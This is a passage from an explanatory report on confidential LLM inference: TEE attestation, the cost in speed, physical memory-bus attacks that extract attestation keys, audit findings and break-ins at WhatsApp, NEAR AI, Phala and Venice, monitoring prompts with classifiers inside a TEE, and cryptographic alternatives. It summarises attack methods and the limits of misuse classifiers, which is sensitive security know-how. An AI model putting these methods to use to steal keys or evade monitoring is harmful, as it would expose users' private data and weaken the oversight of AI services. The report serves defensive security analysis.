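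The details about OpenAI come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). OpenAI first presented its private inference feature on 29 September, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026).

All these designs also depend on the program that checks the attestation. Meta writes the WhatsApp app, so it could release a version that skips the check. But researchers can examine an app that millions of people install, and users can export WhatsApp's attestation records. A web page is harder to examine because the provider can send different code to each visitor.

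### What protection costs in speed

Encryption adds little delay to most requests. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Some of the team work for Phala, which sells confidential inference, but other researchers reported a similar effect in *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and colleagues, 2025). They measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on H100s, which shrank as the workload grew.

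The slowdown is small because the GPU computes at nearly full speed and only the data entering or leaving it needs encryption. The encrypted channel carries four gigabytes a second, so a lease of 10,000 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes of text, crosses it in about 10 microseconds. A model with 70 billion weights needs several seconds to process that text. Delays are more noticeable for larger transfers, such as loading the model's 140 gigabytes of weights, which would take 35 seconds over the same channel, or bringing back the lease's 3.3-gigabyte KV cache from ordinary memory, which would take 0.8 seconds.

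A provider's privacy rules can slow the service more than the encryption does. WhatsApp's system keeps no KV cache after a request, so the model must reprocess the whole conversation at every turn. If Ana asks ten questions about the lease, the system processes the lease ten times. At 0.45 milliseconds per token, this takes 45 seconds in total instead of 4.5. The rule removes the timing leak between customers that a shared cache creates, but a separate cache for each customer inside the TEE would also remove it and keep most of the speed.

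### Attacks on the memory chips

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. All three require physical access to the server.

The first, Battering RAM, used a board costing about $50 to redirect the processor's memory accesses. It exposed data protected by SGX, an older Intel technology, and defeated the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. The processor encrypted its data correctly but could not reliably detect when the board returned the wrong ciphertext.

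WireTap and TEE.fail only recorded the traffic. On the affected processors, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secret keys. WireTap recovered an SGX attestation key this way from a DDR4 server. On newer DDR5 servers, TEE.fail used less than $1,000 of equipment to recover Intel attestation keys and extract secrets from a virtual machine protected by AMD.

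With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a false report saying that an ordinary server is a TEE. TEE.fail showed that this could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection. Ana's app would then encrypt her chat for a machine whose data the attacker can read.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. A technical reason for this limit is that a processor has to store and check extra data for every part of memory to detect old or moved ciphertext. Early versions of SGX did this, but only for a protected area far too small for a language model.

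The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers or a curious employee with a remote login. It is much weaker for a customer who distrusts the data centre's owner, because the owner can open the server. Confidential inference therefore still depends on the data centre's locks, cameras and staff checks.

A provider can make a stolen key harder to use elsewhere. With Apple's hardware ledger and its requirement for two independent manufacturers, a key from a second-hand server should not be enough. Meta lists its authorised processors in the public log. An insider who attacks a listed processor would pass that check, but the relay would still make it difficult to obtain a particular person's messages.

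### Genuine attestation, unsafe software

The protected software can also leak data when attestation is correct. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them serious, that the security firm Trail of Bits found before WhatsApp's system launched.

In one case, the system loaded settings after the processor had computed the measurement, so the measurement did not cover them. A malicious insider at Meta could have used a setting to load extra code that copied every message without changing the measurement. In another, the system accepted the version the firmware reported instead of checking AMD's signed certificate, so vulnerable firmware could have passed as new.

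Meta fully fixed 16 problems before launch and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and gave reasons for each. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features if developers get the details right, and expected other systems to contain similar mistakes. The audit is evidence for the approach as well as against it, since specialists found the flaws and Meta repaired the serious ones without new hardware.

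NEAR AI's break-in in November 2026 exploited a flaw in code that the attestation covered. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, traces it to an SGLang function for updating weights that could also run code. The function should have required an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had not set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let an outside request reach the function. The TEE worked as designed, but the program it protected carried out the attacker's instructions.

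Because NEAR AI published its code and attestation records, outsiders had already noticed part of the problem. The app maker teemoon had warned in August that these functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It missed the two flaws that the attacker combined. Open code lets people find such errors, but only if someone reviews it. According to Miller, the software underlying both NEAR AI's and Phala's services had one professional audit, in 2025, and the rest of the software had none.

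The Phala server that an attacker took over lacked its full protections because it was running in developer mode. Most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, so users' devices probably never checked an attestation. An aggregator that decrypts a prompt to route it breaks the protected path, even if the final provider uses a TEE.

A reseller that passes on encrypted prompts may still be able to read the answers if it controls other parts of the exchange. Venice, which resells such services, sent the key for encrypting the answer outside the encrypted part of the request. Its server rewrote this outer part each time, so an insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed this flaw. The key belongs inside the encrypted part, where the reseller cannot replace it.

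Apple's newer design is meant to limit the damage from such flaws. A separate process reads incoming network data, the system frequently restarts shared inference software, and another virtual machine holds the attested keys. An attacker who takes over the serving engine could still read the prompts it is processing, but would find it harder to keep control of the engine or steal the keys.

### What remains outside the protected area

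A TEE does not protect prompts that the software writes to ordinary logs or sends to outside tools. WhatsApp's system exports only approved types of log lines and counters, which makes accidental leaks less likely but gives engineers less information when something fails.

The hardware does not prevent every side channel either. AMD's protections do not cover some attacks in which one program infers another's activity from their shared processor cache, so providers need separate defences, such as limits on which programs share a processor. A TEE also does not hide the size and timing of encrypted answers from an eavesdropper.

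### Monitoring prompts that the provider cannot read

If a provider's staff cannot read prompts to investigate misuse, the provider can instead run an automatic classifier inside the TEE to check each prompt and block forbidden requests. Anthropic suggests that its loader could require a classifier's signature before running the model.

This works for misuse that is visible in one request, but not for patterns across many requests if the system keeps no record of earlier ones, as in WhatsApp's design. WhatsApp also uses anonymous credentials, so Meta could not tell from a warning which account to suspend. A business service can keep more information, and OpenAI is pairing Private Inference with its Private Safety Processing.

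Any warning that leaves the TEE reveals something about the prompt. Even the amount of traffic to a classifier could reveal its result, so Meta hides that too. Attestation can show customers which classifier is running and what it is allowed to report. The provider can keep the classifier's weights secret to make it harder to evade, but outsiders then cannot fully check what triggers a warning. Confidential inference therefore allows monitoring, but a business service that watches for patterns has to give up some of the privacy that WhatsApp's design offers.

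### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, customers would not have to trust the hardware with readable text. The server computes on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the customer can decrypt. For example, Ana wants a server to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. She adds a secret 100 to the first and a secret 200 to the second, and sends 105 and 207. The server returns 312, and Ana subtracts 300 to get 12. Real schemes are far more complex because they must also support multiplication and the other operations in a language model.

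Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, is still too slow for ordinary use. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that it was not yet practical at the scale of AI inference. THOR, a system that uses it, took 10.43 minutes on one GPU to process a short text with BERT-base, a 2018 model with only 110 million weights. The same task takes a fraction of a second without encryption.

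Another method, secure multi-party computation, splits the data among several servers so that none can read it alone. The servers have to belong to organisations that will not combine their shares of the data. PUMA, a system published in 2023, needed about five minutes to generate one token with a model of 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. Newer systems may be faster, but they would need an enormous improvement to match the few per cent by which a TEE slows inference.

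Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method for a provider to commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced each answer. The proof would expose an aggregator that secretly substituted a cheaper model. Such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, though Anthropic has since reported progress. A proof would remain valid even if someone had stolen a TEE's attestation key, but it would not stop the thief from reading the prompt.
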